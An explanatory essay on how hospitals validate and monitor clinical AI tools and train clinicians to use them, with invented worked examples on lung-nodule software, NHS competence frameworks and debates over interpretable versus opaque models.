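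Before the hospital uses a new tool, the steward tests it on recent local patients whose diagnoses are already known. Mashar, Chawla and colleagues recommend in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care* (2023) that each institution assemble its own test cases to reflect its equipment, procedures and patients. Establishing the right answers is the laborious part. If the software outlines lesions, for example, a specialist has to outline them by hand on every test scan.

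A tool's measured performance can be very different when outsiders test it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records. In an outside evaluation, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised figure. AUROC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

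If the tool passes, the next stage is silent running, in which the software scores new patients but clinicians do not see the results. Cosgriff and colleagues recommend this before any deployment. It can expose faults in live data that do not appear in a tidy set of test cases. Mashar and colleagues give the example of an oxygen probe that sends "97" to software that requires "97%". Silent running cannot show how doctors will respond to the tool, so Cosgriff and colleagues would follow it with a stage in which clinicians see the results and the hospital measures what happens to patients.

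If the developer allows hospitals to change the threshold, the steward also has to choose it. In the referral clinic, the higher threshold from the screening example, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would cut the number of flags from 180 to 125 and raise the share of correct flags from 50% to 64%, but it would leave 20 cancers unflagged instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how carefully radiologists read unflagged scans and how much time they lose to false alarms, so the steward should make the decision with them.

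Finally, users need to know what the tool is for. ACR Bulletin's *AI Transparency* (2021) describes a one-page label that a team at Duke designed after noticing two misunderstandings. One clinician believed the team's sepsis model read all the doctors' notes for signs of sepsis, when it used only structured data such as vital signs, drugs and test results. Others, once used to a tool, began to consider it for purposes nobody had tested. The "Model Facts" label therefore has sections on how the model works, its performance, its proper uses and warnings. Some doctors wanted more information, so the team also wrote an instruction manual for its models that predict death.

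With a label like this, doctors would have answers to many of the routine questions they might otherwise take to an interpreting specialist. But the Duke team reported at the end of 2021 that most AI products still had neither a label nor a manual. A label can also go out of date if the tool's accuracy changes.

### What a monthly audit can reveal

Drift has many causes. Mashar and colleagues mention a new CT scanner that produces thinner slices, and the arrival of COVID-19, which a chest X-ray model trained in 2018 could not distinguish from ordinary pneumonia. The amount of drift varies a good deal, so a hospital can only know how much its own tool drifts by measuring it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a risk score used by the US Veterans Health Administration. *A framework for safe,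 ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC moved between 0.66 and 0.74 within 19 weeks of deployment.

Suppose the referral clinic scans 1,000 patients a month and, for simplicity, exactly 100 of them have cancer. In April its technicians change a scanner setting, which smooths the images slightly, and the nodule software begins to miss small cancers. The figures in this table are invented.

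| Month | Cancers flagged | Cancers with no flag | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 91 | 9 | 88 | 179 |
| February | 89 | 11 | 93 | 182 |
| March | 90 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| April (new setting) | 80 | 20 | 97 | 177 |
| May | 77 | 23 | 101 | 178 |
| June | 78 | 22 | 99 | 177 |

The tool now misses twice as many cancers, but the clinic's ten radiologists are unlikely to notice. Each sees about ten patients with cancer a month. The tool used to miss about one of the ten and now misses about two, but even before April it would have missed two or more for about one radiologist in four in any given month. No single miss looks unusual either, because the tool has always missed a few cancers.

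The steward can see the change because she has the results for all 100 cancers. If the sensitivity were still 90%, the number flagged would typically differ from 90 by about three through chance, and hardly ever by more than nine. She therefore decided in advance to investigate any month in which the tool flags fewer than 81. It flags 80 in April, and the figures for May and June confirm that this was not a fluke.

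The steward would have missed the problem if she had run only the easiest audit, counting flags, because the total barely moved. The audit also has to include patients the tool did not flag, and the hospital may need many months to learn which of them had cancer. In the meantime, she can watch for warning signs that do not depend on a diagnosis, such as a change in scanner settings or in the average score. It would be even better if the technicians could tell her about the new setting beforehand so that she can test it.

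Once she has found the cause, she might restore the old setting, ask the developer for a fix, limit the tool to scans from another machine or withdraw it. Retraining the model is riskier. Mashar and colleagues warn that new training data with too many malignant nodules could bias a model towards predicting cancer. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022), which proposes hospital units for this work, notes that hospitals have long used quality-control methods suited to monitoring a fixed algorithm, but that methods for continually updating one are still immature.

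Withdrawing the tool is easier if the hospital has agreed beforehand how bad its results must be before it is switched off, and who can do that. The steward may also want radiologists to recheck the unflagged scans from April to June, which include 65 cancers, although some of those will have been obvious to the radiologist without help. To find the scans, she needs the record of which patients had a "dose of AI".

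The steward found the fault by comparing the software's results with the eventual diagnoses, so she did not need to follow its reasoning. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, most prediction failures in health care AI come from differences between the patients in the evaluation and the patients on whom hospitals use the tool. These differences show up across groups but seldom in a single patient. If the claim is right, a steward can detect most of these failures, while even a well-trained clinician at the bedside can detect few of them. This is the best argument for paying for stewards before funding interpreting specialists.

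### How many hospitals test their tools

The most detailed figures come from a survey of American hospitals conducted between April and September 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), written for the US government, analyses the results. Seventy-one percent of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records. The table shows how many of those hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models on local data.

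| Evaluated all or most models, 2024 | All users | Members of a hospital system | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| For bias | 57% | 62% | 31% |
| After deployment | 58% | 62% | 38% |

Hospitals are testing models more than they did. In 2023, 63% reported evaluating them for accuracy and 44% for bias. But only about half of the hospitals invited responded, and their answers cover scheduling and billing models as well as clinical ones. In 15% of hospitals, the respondent, who was meant to be the person who knew most about health IT, did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models for accuracy.

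Hospitals also mean different things by testing. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* (2026) reports on interviews with 27 American health care leaders in May and June 2026. Among organisations using outside suppliers' tools, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated environment for doing so. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow ran properly, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time. The national percentages may therefore count some hospitals that did fairly limited testing.

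They also leave out generative AI, including the language models that write out diagnoses. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) bases the finding in its title on a survey from April to October 2025. To audit free text, a steward needs someone to judge whether each answer was right, and cannot simply count flags and misses.

Hospitals usually spread responsibility for this work across several people or groups. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals using predictive AI, 66% had a committee or task force for it, 55% held a designated senior executive accountable, and 74% named more than one accountable party. Having several groups monitor the tools may catch more errors, but each group may also assume that another is doing it. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a study based on 55 interviews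 in four European countries, found that an unclear division of tasks and responsibilities was a recurring source of tension.

One remedy is a chief health AI officer, an executive who is responsible for all of a hospital's AI tools and can order their withdrawal. The 2024 survey did not count this title. Its examples of senior executives were chief information officers and directors of technology, many of whom have other duties. The new role helps only if the executive has staff to run the audits and the authority to overrule a department that wants to keep its software.

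Outside bodies have begun to ask for this kind of oversight. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group, issued guidance on local validation and monitoring. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Two of the commission's executives told Healthcare Dive that to earn it, a hospital needs a governance structure, a register of its AI products, monitoring and staff training.

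According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the Joint Commission's certification programme does not validate individual products. The Joint Commission considered specifying who should sit on a hospital's governing group, but dropped the idea because staff in small hospitals may do several jobs. The chief operating officer, for example, may also do maintenance and draw blood. This flexibility allows small hospitals to earn the certificate, but it also means that two certified hospitals could test the same software to very different standards.

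### Where stewardship falls short

Besides lacking staff, small hospitals see too few patients to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely each month. A clinic a tenth the size of the one in the example would see about ten cancers a month. If the tool flagged nine of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98%. The clinic would need ten months to collect as many cancers as the larger one sees in April, and the scanner settings might have changed again by then.

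Hospitals could pool their results. *Algor-ethics* (2024) suggests joining local clinical AI departments in one virtual institution, and Mashar and colleagues propose a national set of test cases chosen by experts. Both would help a small hospital reject a bad product. They would be less useful for detecting a fault in one hospital's scanner, because its effect would be lost in the pooled figures.

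Suppliers control much of the information a steward needs. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. A company may decline to say which patients it trained a model on, or may alter the model without explaining the change. Some predictive models fall outside device regulation, as MedTech Dive notes, so they may not have a public summary. A steward can still measure such a tool's results, but she will find it harder to work out why they changed or to predict where the tool will fail next. A hospital has the most leverage to get this information before it signs the contract.

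A good average can also hide poor results in a small group. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 900 monthly patients without cancer have scars from old tuberculosis, and the software raises false alarms in 20% of them instead of 10%. That adds four false alarms to the usual 90, too few to stand out from ordinary monthly variation. The steward can audit that group separately if she thinks of it, but with only 40 patients a month she would have too few cases, as the small hospital does.

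Even a perfect audit does not show whether an individual result is correct. In January, when the nodule software was working normally, 88 of its 179 flags were wrong. The steward could have told a radiologist that about half of the flags were false alarms, but the radiologist would still have had to read each scan to judge which ones.

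## Proposals to train every clinician

A steward can measure how a tool performs, but the clinician still has to judge each result. People who want to train every clinician argue that whoever acts on a result must understand the tool that produced it, because no specialist will be present for most decisions.

The referral clinic's workload supports these proposals. Its nodule software produces about 180 flags a month. If each flag needed a half-hour consultation like the one about the man's nodule, covering them all would take 90 hours, more than half of one person's working month, and the clinic may use several other tools. The 820 scans without a flag also need interpretation, since about ten of them show cancers that the software missed.

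A hospital that employs interpreting specialists could limit consultations to doubtful cases, but it would still have to train its other clinicians enough to recognise those cases. In the case of the man who grew up where tuberculosis was common, the specialist could help only because the chest physician called her. *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* compares this training to the way medical students rotate through every specialty. A future surgeon learns to spot a cardiac emergency and to know when to ask for advice, without becoming a cardiologist.

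Confidence in a tool also has to vary from patient to patient. Nix, Onisiforou and Painter (2022), in *Developing healthcare workers’ confidence in AI*, a report for England's National Health Service (NHS), point out that a clinician can reasonably trust a tool in general and still doubt one of its predictions when it contradicts strong clinical evidence or the situation is unusual. The clinician who knows the patient is best placed to notice this, but may not be an expert in the relevant test. Nix and colleagues cite a survey of 240 AI technologies at various stages of deployment in the NHS, which identified general practitioners as direct users of 13% of them and clinical radiologists as direct users of 15%.

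*Understanding and training* uses MRI to illustrate the kind of "understanding" clinicians need. A general doctor needs to know only a little about the physics of the scanner, but she has to know when to order a scan, how to explain the result and when it could mislead her. Similarly, a clinician would learn what an AI tool is for and how well it has performed, and would leave the model's inner workings to others.

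### From the Topol Review to the NHS reports

In the United Kingdom, the idea goes back to the Topol Review (2019), which the American cardiologist Eric Topol led for the health secretary. It recommended training all healthcare professionals in where health data come from, the ethics of AI, and how to appraise and interpret AI tools. According to Clinical Scientific Computing's *NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI*, the review also recommended posts that would give some clinicians dedicated time to introduce AI, and the fellowship grew out of that recommendation.

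Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab, a body that promoted AI in the health service, followed the review with two reports. *Understanding healthcare workers' confidence in AI* (Health Education England, 2022) examined what makes staff more or less confident in AI. In the second report, Nix and colleagues set out what staff should learn. They reviewed the literature and interviewed healthcare workers, developers, regulators and academics, then sorted the workforce into five groups.

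| Group | Main work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shapers | Set national policy, rules and guidelines | Regulators, NHS leaders |
| Drivers | Lead, fund and buy AI locally | Chief information officers, regional boards |
| Creators | Build and test tools | Data scientists, clinicians who work with developers |
| Embedders | Install, check and monitor tools, and train their users | Informaticians, IT and safety teams |
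| Users | Apply tools in their work and explain them to patients | Clinicians, administrative staff |

The groups describe roles, so one doctor can belong to several. Drivers and embedders share most of the steward's work. Embedders also advise users, possibly including on questions about one patient's result. Health Education England's *Specialist AI skills within the NHS* calls for clear jobs and career paths for "digital and AI specialist clinicians", so the NHS plan combines general training with specialists. Under this plan, however, ordinary users would do the explaining to patients. Nix and colleagues describe these users as "AI counsellors", which gives every clinician part of the job that Fiske and colleagues wanted a new profession to do.

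The plan has three levels of training. Everyone would receive basic training, people in each of the five groups would receive more advanced training suited to their role, and users would also receive training on each product. The basic level aims only at "awareness" and "familiarity". A nurse or doctor would learn, for example, that automation bias exists and that a model can be less accurate for some groups of patients, but could complete the training without being able to work out what a flag means in their own clinic.

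Training on each product is more demanding. Users should know who is liable if the tool is wrong, which cases are likely to mislead it, how to interpret any explanation or probability it displays, and what to do when it contradicts their own judgement. They should also be able to weigh its prediction against everything else they know about the patient. These skills are the most likely to change a decision, and the plan leaves much of the teaching to whoever introduces the product.

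### Skills that an examiner could test

A competence is a stated skill that a clinician can learn and an examiner can assess. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, list the competences they think doctors in their field need. They compare these to the competence needed to use ultrasound safely, and say they are not asking every gynecologist to become a data scientist. Apart from data protection, their list applies to the lung-nodule software as follows.

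| Competence | What a clinician should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Say that the software looks for nodules on chest CT and does not rule out other diseases |
| Accuracy figures | Work out what share of flags are right in her own clinic |
| Unusual patients and implausible results | Notice that old tuberculosis or thick slices could mislead the software |
| Uncertainty | Explain that a score of 0.62 is not a 62% chance of cancer |
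| Reliance or override | Record whether she followed the flag, and why |
| Telling the patient | Say what the software contributed and who made the decision |
| Reporting failures | Tell the steward about faults and safety concerns |

An examiner could use a short calculation to test whether clinicians can interpret accuracy figures. The examiner tells a candidate that the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 2% of the patients at her new clinic have lung cancer. She has to work out how likely cancer is in a patient the software flags and in one it doesn't. Among 1,000 patients, 20 have cancer and the software flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 people without cancer, so 18 of the 116 flagged patients, or about 16%, have cancer. Of the 884 patients without a flag, two have cancer, or about one in 440.

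A candidate who says that 90% of the flags are right has confused the share of cancers that the software flags with the share of flags that are cancers. A rough answer should be enough to pass, because candidates need to know that most flags in this clinic are false alarms, and whether they put the share that are cancers at 15% or 20% makes little difference to their patients.

To test whether she recognises unusual patients, the examiner could give her the developer's summary and four scans with their results. The summary says that the software needs slices no more than 2 mm thick, that the developer excluded people with a previous cancer from its tests, and that the test patients came from places where tuberculosis is rare. The scans belong to:

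- a 64-year-old smoker with thin slices and no unusual history
- a woman whose scan has 5 mm slices
- a man who had bowel cancer four years ago
- a man who grew up where tuberculosis is common.

The candidate should use the smoker's result as usual and request a scan with thinner slices for the woman. She should give the software little weight for the man with a previous cancer, since his nodule may have spread from the bowel and the developer never tested the software on patients like him. The last man meets all the written conditions, so she has to compare him with the patients in the developer's tests to see that a flag on his scan deserves extra caution. The examiner needs to include the smoker because otherwise a candidate who distrusted every result would get full marks.

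In a third task, clinicians could override a result, record the decision and tell the patient. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education*, suggest using the format of an objective structured clinical examination, in which candidates carry out a clinical task at each of several timed stations. In their example, the candidate interprets an AI recommendation, identifies its possible limits, explains the uncertainty to a patient and writes down her decision and reasons.

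With the nodule tool, the candidate might see a small nodule that the software has flagged with a score of 0.58, and a scan from three years ago that shows it at the same size. An actor plays the patient, who has read the word "flagged" in his online record and is frightened. The candidate should explain that about half of the software's flags in this clinic are false alarms and that a nodule that has not grown in three years is very unlikely to be cancer. Her note should record the software's result and version, the comparison with the older scan and her decision to override the flag. She should lose marks if she writes only "AI result reviewed", because nobody could tell whether she had followed the software.

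She would not need to report this false alarm as a fault, because the clinic gets about 90 a month. But if clinicians record their overrides in a standard form, the steward can count them and investigate a sudden rise.

Park and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and have not yet shown that the examples measure what they should. One difficulty is that candidates expect traps in an examination, so they may check a result carefully there but accept the same result when busy at work. A hospital could observe more typical behaviour by including a few wrong results in routine teaching cases without warning.

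### What supports the competence frameworks

A competence framework lists such skills for a profession. Park and colleagues built theirs from interviews with 13 experts in South Korea between October 2022 and October 2025. It divides health professionals into users, developers and leaders. Users need a basic grasp of machine learning and data, the ability to choose suitable tools and decide when to rely on them, and professional habits such as checking results and staying accountable. Developers also learn to evaluate tools and to translate clinical needs into technical ones, while leaders learn to plan and govern. Most clinicians would be users. One expert guessed that an AI course would inspire two or three students in a class of ninety to lead the field.

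The experts disagreed about how much machine learning a user should know. One said that a driver can feel a failing car engine shake, but AI gives no such warning, so doctors need to learn more about how it works. Another thought that doctors did not need to learn machine learning itself. A specialist in crowns and dentures said that students who neglect the basics of dentistry will not be able to tell whether an AI-generated design is sound. Park and colleagues tentatively conclude that everyone should learn a minimum about machine learning and data.

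The problem raised in the engine comparison is real, but teaching clinicians how the software works might not solve it. Knowing how a network learns would not have helped the radiologists in the scanner example notice one extra miss a month. The dental specialist's point is stronger for software that reads images than for a five-year risk score, which a clinician cannot check by looking again.

The frameworks also divide the work differently.

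| Framework | How it divides people | What it draws on | What it asks of an ordinary clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix and colleagues, 2022 | Five groups | Literature review and interviews | Know AI's limits in general, and weigh the results of each tool she uses |
| *Understanding and training*, 2024 | General clinicians and AI specialists | Narrative review | Judge whether a tool suits a patient, write good prompts and verify a language model's claims |
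| Park and colleagues, 2026 | Users, developers and leaders | 13 expert interviews | Understand basic machine learning, question the data and choose suitable tools |
| Santangelo and colleagues, 2026 | One list for clinicians | Narrative review of 41 sources | Use, question, record and report on a tool |

Park and colleagues expect users to compare and select tools, while Nix and colleagues give most of that work to drivers, with advice from embedders. The NHS division of work seems more sensible in a hospital with a competent steward. A radiologist has to know the limits of the nodule software she uses, but she rarely needs to know how to choose between competing products.

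None of the papers proposing these four frameworks tested whether clinicians with the listed skills make better decisions. Park and colleagues call their framework "hypothesis-generating". Seven of their 13 experts worked in dentistry or dental AI, and the researchers chose all 13 for their expertise in AI, so the group did not represent ordinary users. It also included no patients.

Park and colleagues report that the Association of American Medical Colleges is developing competences that run from medical school to continuing education. An international advisory committee on AI in medical education has made recommendations for individuals, institutions and systems. Khamis and colleagues drew on that committee's work and on UNESCO's AI frameworks for students and teachers to propose a framework for training medical teachers.

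The frameworks agree on many points, particularly that clinicians should know a tool's limits and remain accountable for their decisions. But they were not developed independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Park and colleagues used earlier frameworks to guide their analysis. Nix and Painter, who wrote the second NHS report with Onisiforou, also co-wrote the *AI and Digital Healthcare Technologies Capability framework* with Davies, Abdulhussein and colleagues. Park and colleagues propose a Delphi study next, in which clinicians, patients, regulators and others would comment on their list over several rounds. That would show whether more people accept the list, but it would not test whether teaching it makes patients safer.

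Researchers have seldom measured the skills directly. Iyamu, Wheelans and colleagues (2026), in *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers*, found 12 relevant studies published up to May 2025, ten of them about students or trainees. Most of the measurements came from self-rating questionnaires. One common scale has 12 items on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, each with seven possible answers. A confident student can score well on it without being able to calculate how likely a patient flagged by an AI tool is to have the condition.

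In one exception, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave trainee general practitioners in China answers from a language model and asked them to mark each one correct, incorrect or uncertain. Iyamu and colleagues also found that researchers rarely assessed whether health workers could explain AI results to other people. This is a serious gap because Nix and colleagues and Santangelo and colleagues both expect clinicians to give such explanations.

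### The training clinicians receive

Training in practice falls well short of the frameworks. In the AMA's 2026 survey, more than a quarter of US physicians had received no AI training. In 2022, Health Education England's interviewees said that clinicians could learn digital and AI skills only by studying voluntarily in their own time or by taking time out of their training. University and postgraduate courses generally did not cover these skills.

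Training ranges in length from two-year fellowships to a single demonstration of one product. Nix and colleagues reported that most NHS users relied on suppliers for product training, and that no standards or regulations specified what it had to contain. The EU's AI Act has provisions on AI literacy, but a legal duty to train staff would not by itself determine what they should learn or who should examine them.

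*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how staff at a large public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, learned to use commercial software that marks possible abnormalities on CT scans. The researchers conducted 43 interviews with radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners. They held 16 before the software arrived, nine during the eight-week rollout and 18 afterwards.

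Most of the learning was informal. One trainee radiologist remembered a single meeting where someone announced that the software was coming. Another had no formal session and "just figured it out". The supplier gave a demonstration partway through the rollout, but not everyone attended, and some who did found it remote from their daily work. A radiographer said afterwards that the department had not told most radiographers about the software. Staff also changed frequently, so people who had worked out how to use the software moved on and newcomers had to start again.

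The radiologists developed very different habits for using the software. One looked for nodules first and then compared the findings with the software's. Another used it as a final check on complicated scans and held finished reports back for a few hours in case it produced something new. A third usually ignored it as clutter. These differences matter for safety because a radiologist who reads the scan first gives an independent opinion, while one who starts from the software's marks may not. The department could have discussed which order to follow, but each radiologist decided alone.

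The staff were open to training. One consultant suggested monthly sessions on AI cases, and a trainee wanted AI to become an "integral, assessed part" of the specialty's training programme. Another said that the radiologists' professional college told trainees to learn about AI but gave them little practical guidance. The study covers one hospital and one product, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It also did not compare trained with untrained staff, so it cannot show that better training would have improved their decisions.

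### Time, teachers and changing tools

Medical schools have little room for a new subject, and teaching AI takes time away from learning to read scans. Park and colleagues suggest making the skills for users compulsory and those for developers and leaders optional, or moving some teaching to the postgraduate years, when doctors have more clinical experience to apply it to. Some of the material also fits into existing courses. Medical students already learn about sensitivity, specificity and predictive value for blood tests, so a teacher could replace one of those exercises with the nodule calculation.

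Training on individual products would take more time. If 400 clinicians in a hospital each use five AI tools and need an hour's training a year on each tool, they would spend 2,000 hours a year in training, not counting the teachers' time. That is slightly more than one full-time interpreting specialist would work in a year. The training would reach clinicians on night shifts, when the specialist would probably be at home, but each clinician would know far less than the specialist.

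Qualified teachers are also scarce. Park and colleagues note that most people who teach health professionals did their own training before AI became important in clinical work. They suggest pairing clinical teachers with AI specialists, and sharing courses between institutions until more teachers are ready. Universal training would therefore need some specialists from the start, at least to teach.

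Rapid change in the tools is a bigger problem for some skills than for others. A software update doesn't alter the formula for positive predictive value, but it may change which patients the tool is likely to get wrong. Nix and colleagues therefore want embedders to update the training as each product changes. Several of the experts whom Park and colleagues interviewed saw continual learning as part of being a good doctor. That is reasonable, but clinicians could end up doing the learning in their own time. Santangelo and colleagues say hospitals must share the burden by providing training and technical support and by checking that staff are competent to use the tools.

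Where staff turnover is high, as in Brisbane, a single launch event is not enough. Naicker and colleagues recommend short modules for new arrivals, regular refreshers and a shared store of materials. A hospital could also require clinicians to pass a brief test before using a high-risk tool, though it would need a plan for locum doctors who start an evening shift without having taken it.

Relying on suppliers for training creates a conflict of interest. A supplier knows its product best, but it has more reason to teach people how to use the product than when to ignore it. Small suppliers may also lack the staff to train large numbers of people at many hospitals. Nix and colleagues recommend that hospitals and suppliers design the training together, starting when the hospital buys the product, and that staff also have access to teaching materials independent of suppliers. The hospital's contribution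 is essential because its own steward can tell radiologists how the software performs on local patients.

Better training would not have solved all of the problems in Brisbane. One consultant complained the software had circled faeces in a bend of the bowel, and others said it produced too many images and false alarms. Of the 82 barriers that Naicker and colleagues counted in interviews after the rollout, 41 concerned the technology and 18 concerned the organisation, including its training, although these counts do not measure how much each barrier mattered. A radiologist who had learned to judge the software's accuracy might well have decided to use it less.

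## Arguments that interpreters and training are the wrong remedy

Interpreting specialists and universal training are both meant to improve how people act on AI results. Some critics would rather write rules for using the tools, demand proof that the tools work, build tools that clinicians can understand without help, or let the best tools operate without a clinician's check.

### Rules before roles

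In *Clinicians and AI use*, Smith, Downer and Ives (2023) respond to the two NHS reports on health workers' confidence in AI. They argue that the specialist clinicians proposed in the second report would "merely shift the problem". A doctor who disagrees with an AI tool's flag does not know what her regulator expects of her. If she can call a specialist, the specialist faces the same uncertainty about their own role, and the doctor also does not know when she ought to call.

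The case of the man who grew up where tuberculosis was common shows why this matters. His chest physician called a specialist, whose advice made a biopsy harder to justify. If the physician had ordered a biopsy without calling her and had punctured the man's lung, nobody could say whether he should have called, because there is no standard for when to consult. If he postponed the biopsy on her advice and the nodule proved malignant, there would be no standard for judging whether the records of only 40 patients, on which her advice partly rested, were enough.

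Training has the same gap. The second NHS report tells users to follow any guidance from their regulators, although the first acknowledges that clinicians lack guidance on AI. In 2023, Smith and colleagues found no comprehensive guidance covering all the clinical professions. They warn that a course written without it might teach habits that a regulator later condemns, and that different providers might teach different habits. General principles of good practice do not fill the gap. For example, doctors must explain decisions in terms that patients understand, but that principle does not settle what a doctor should say when she cannot follow the tool's reasoning.

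Smith and colleagues therefore want regulators and professional bodies, perhaps with trade unions, to write one set of guidance before hospitals start using the tools. It would cover what users need to know, how they should report faults and when they can or should decline to use a tool. It could also settle how clinicians and developers share responsibility for harm. The paper leaves some difficult questions open, such as whether patients should be able to choose between a treatment that a doctor can explain and a possibly better one that nobody can explain.

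The best reply is that following a useful rule takes knowledge that somebody has to supply. "Use AI tools with appropriate judgement" is too general to settle any case. "Do not rely on the software for patients unlike those in the developer's tests" is more helpful, but somebody has to find out who was in the tests and whether old tuberculosis makes this patient different. The chest physician could not follow that rule without training or advice.

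Smith and colleagues accept part of this, since they also want comprehensive training for clinicians and expect the guidance to change with experience. Their main objection is that guidance should come first. But hospitals already use these tools, and regulators will learn which rules they need partly by seeing what goes wrong. A hospital that creates a specialist post can meet much of the objection by writing down when staff must consult the specialist and what the specialist must record.

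### Proof instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never insisted on knowing how a treatment works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarises his examples, though it disagrees with him. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works remains uncertain. London thinks hospitals should likewise choose AI tools for their accuracy. If the more accurate tool is opaque, a hospital that chooses a simpler one will miss more disease. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy.

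A persuasive explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in 2021. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* groups them with London as reliabilists, who hold that accuracy matters more than explainability and that AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Durán and Jongsma's version, computational reliabilism, concerns what justifies a person in believing an output that she cannot retrace. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, argues that a belief is better justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process can still make occasional errors.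 Evidence of reliability includes the methods and standards used to design, test and maintain the software.

On this view, a radiologist needs good studies of her nodule software and a label listing which patients they covered, not someone to explain why the software gave a score of 0.62. According to Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), Babic and colleagues would accept a sufficiently reliable opaque tool when the stakes are not very high, and would look to well-designed clinical trials when they are. Unlike an interpreter, a trial can measure what happens to patients when real clinicians use the tool, including the mistakes they make with it. Few current tools would meet that standard, since only three FDA-cleared AI devices had results on patient outcomes by December 2025.

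Insisting on explanations could also rule out useful discoveries. A report by the American Medical Association's Council on Science and Public Health (*Reference Committee E*, 2025) describes a model that detects type 2 diabetes from recordings of 11 spoken words. Nobody knows why diabetes should alter the voice this way. The researchers reported accuracy above 70%, but that figure alone is weak evidence that the model works, because calling everyone healthy would be right 90% of the time in a population where 10% of people have diabetes.

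The comparison with drugs fails when an AI tool disagrees with the doctor. Unlike aspirin, the tool offers its own diagnosis, so she has to decide which one to believe. In this invented example, a tool and a doctor each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 740 | 160 | 900 |
| Tool wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
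| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the doctor knows only that the tool is right more often than she is, she should accept every result, and 900 decisions will be right. To do better, she has to find some of the 60 patients whom the tool gets wrong and she gets right, and she can't identify them from the tool's average reliability. If she overrides the tool in 50 patients and is right about 35 of them, the total rises to 920. If she is right about only 20, it falls to 890. If all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only when more than half of her overrides are correct.

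A reliabilist could answer that researchers should measure reliability separately for different kinds of patient, as the specialist did when she divided the nodule scores into bands. That helps until the groups become too small, and then somebody has to judge the individual case. The reliabilist could also say that the doctor should accept every result, but then it is hard to see why she reviews them.

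Similar doubts apply to courses that promise to teach "calibrated trust" in AI. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* reports Hatherley's view that a machine can be reliable but cannot be trusted, because it makes no commitments it could betray. If so, a course in trusting algorithms would teach a confused idea. Ferrario and colleagues avoid this problem with a thinner definition of trust, as relying on a tool while monitoring it less. A clinician who trusts a tool in that sense needs someone else, such as a steward, to keep monitoring it.

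### Tools that need no interpreter

An interpretable model might be a simple score that gives points for a nodule's size and irregular edge and for the patient's age and smoking history. The chest physician could add up the points himself and see, without a specialist's help, that the score does not account for old tuberculosis. He would still have to decide how much that mattered.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an interpretable model can be better for patients even if it is less accurate. If clinicians don't use an opaque tool because they cannot understand it, patients do not benefit from its accuracy. Developers would then have reason to build interpretable models even if clinicians' preference for them were mere prejudice.

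Hatherley and colleagues also think the preference may be justified, because patients benefit only if clinicians respond well to a tool's output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override good algorithmic advice. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

The doctor in the earlier example might do better with a less accurate tool. When she and the opaque tool disagree, she cannot tell which answer is right, so she picks the right one half the time. The interpretable tool gives the right answer for 30 fewer patients, but she can see what it took into account and picks the right answer in three-quarters of the disagreements.

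| Invented figures, per 1,000 patients | Opaque tool | Interpretable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone is right | 900 | 870 |
| Tool and doctor are both right | 740 | 725 |
| Tool and doctor disagree | 220 | 220 |
| Disagreements she settles correctly | 110 | 165 |
| Final decisions that are right | 850 | 890 |

The interpretable tool's advantage of 40 correct decisions depends on the assumption that she settles 75% of disagreements correctly. If she settled fewer than about 57% correctly, the opaque tool would do better. If she accepted every result from the opaque tool, she would be right 900 times, more than with either tool under the 75% assumption. The case for the less accurate model therefore depends on whether seeing a model's steps helps clinicians recognise its errors, which only experiments can show.

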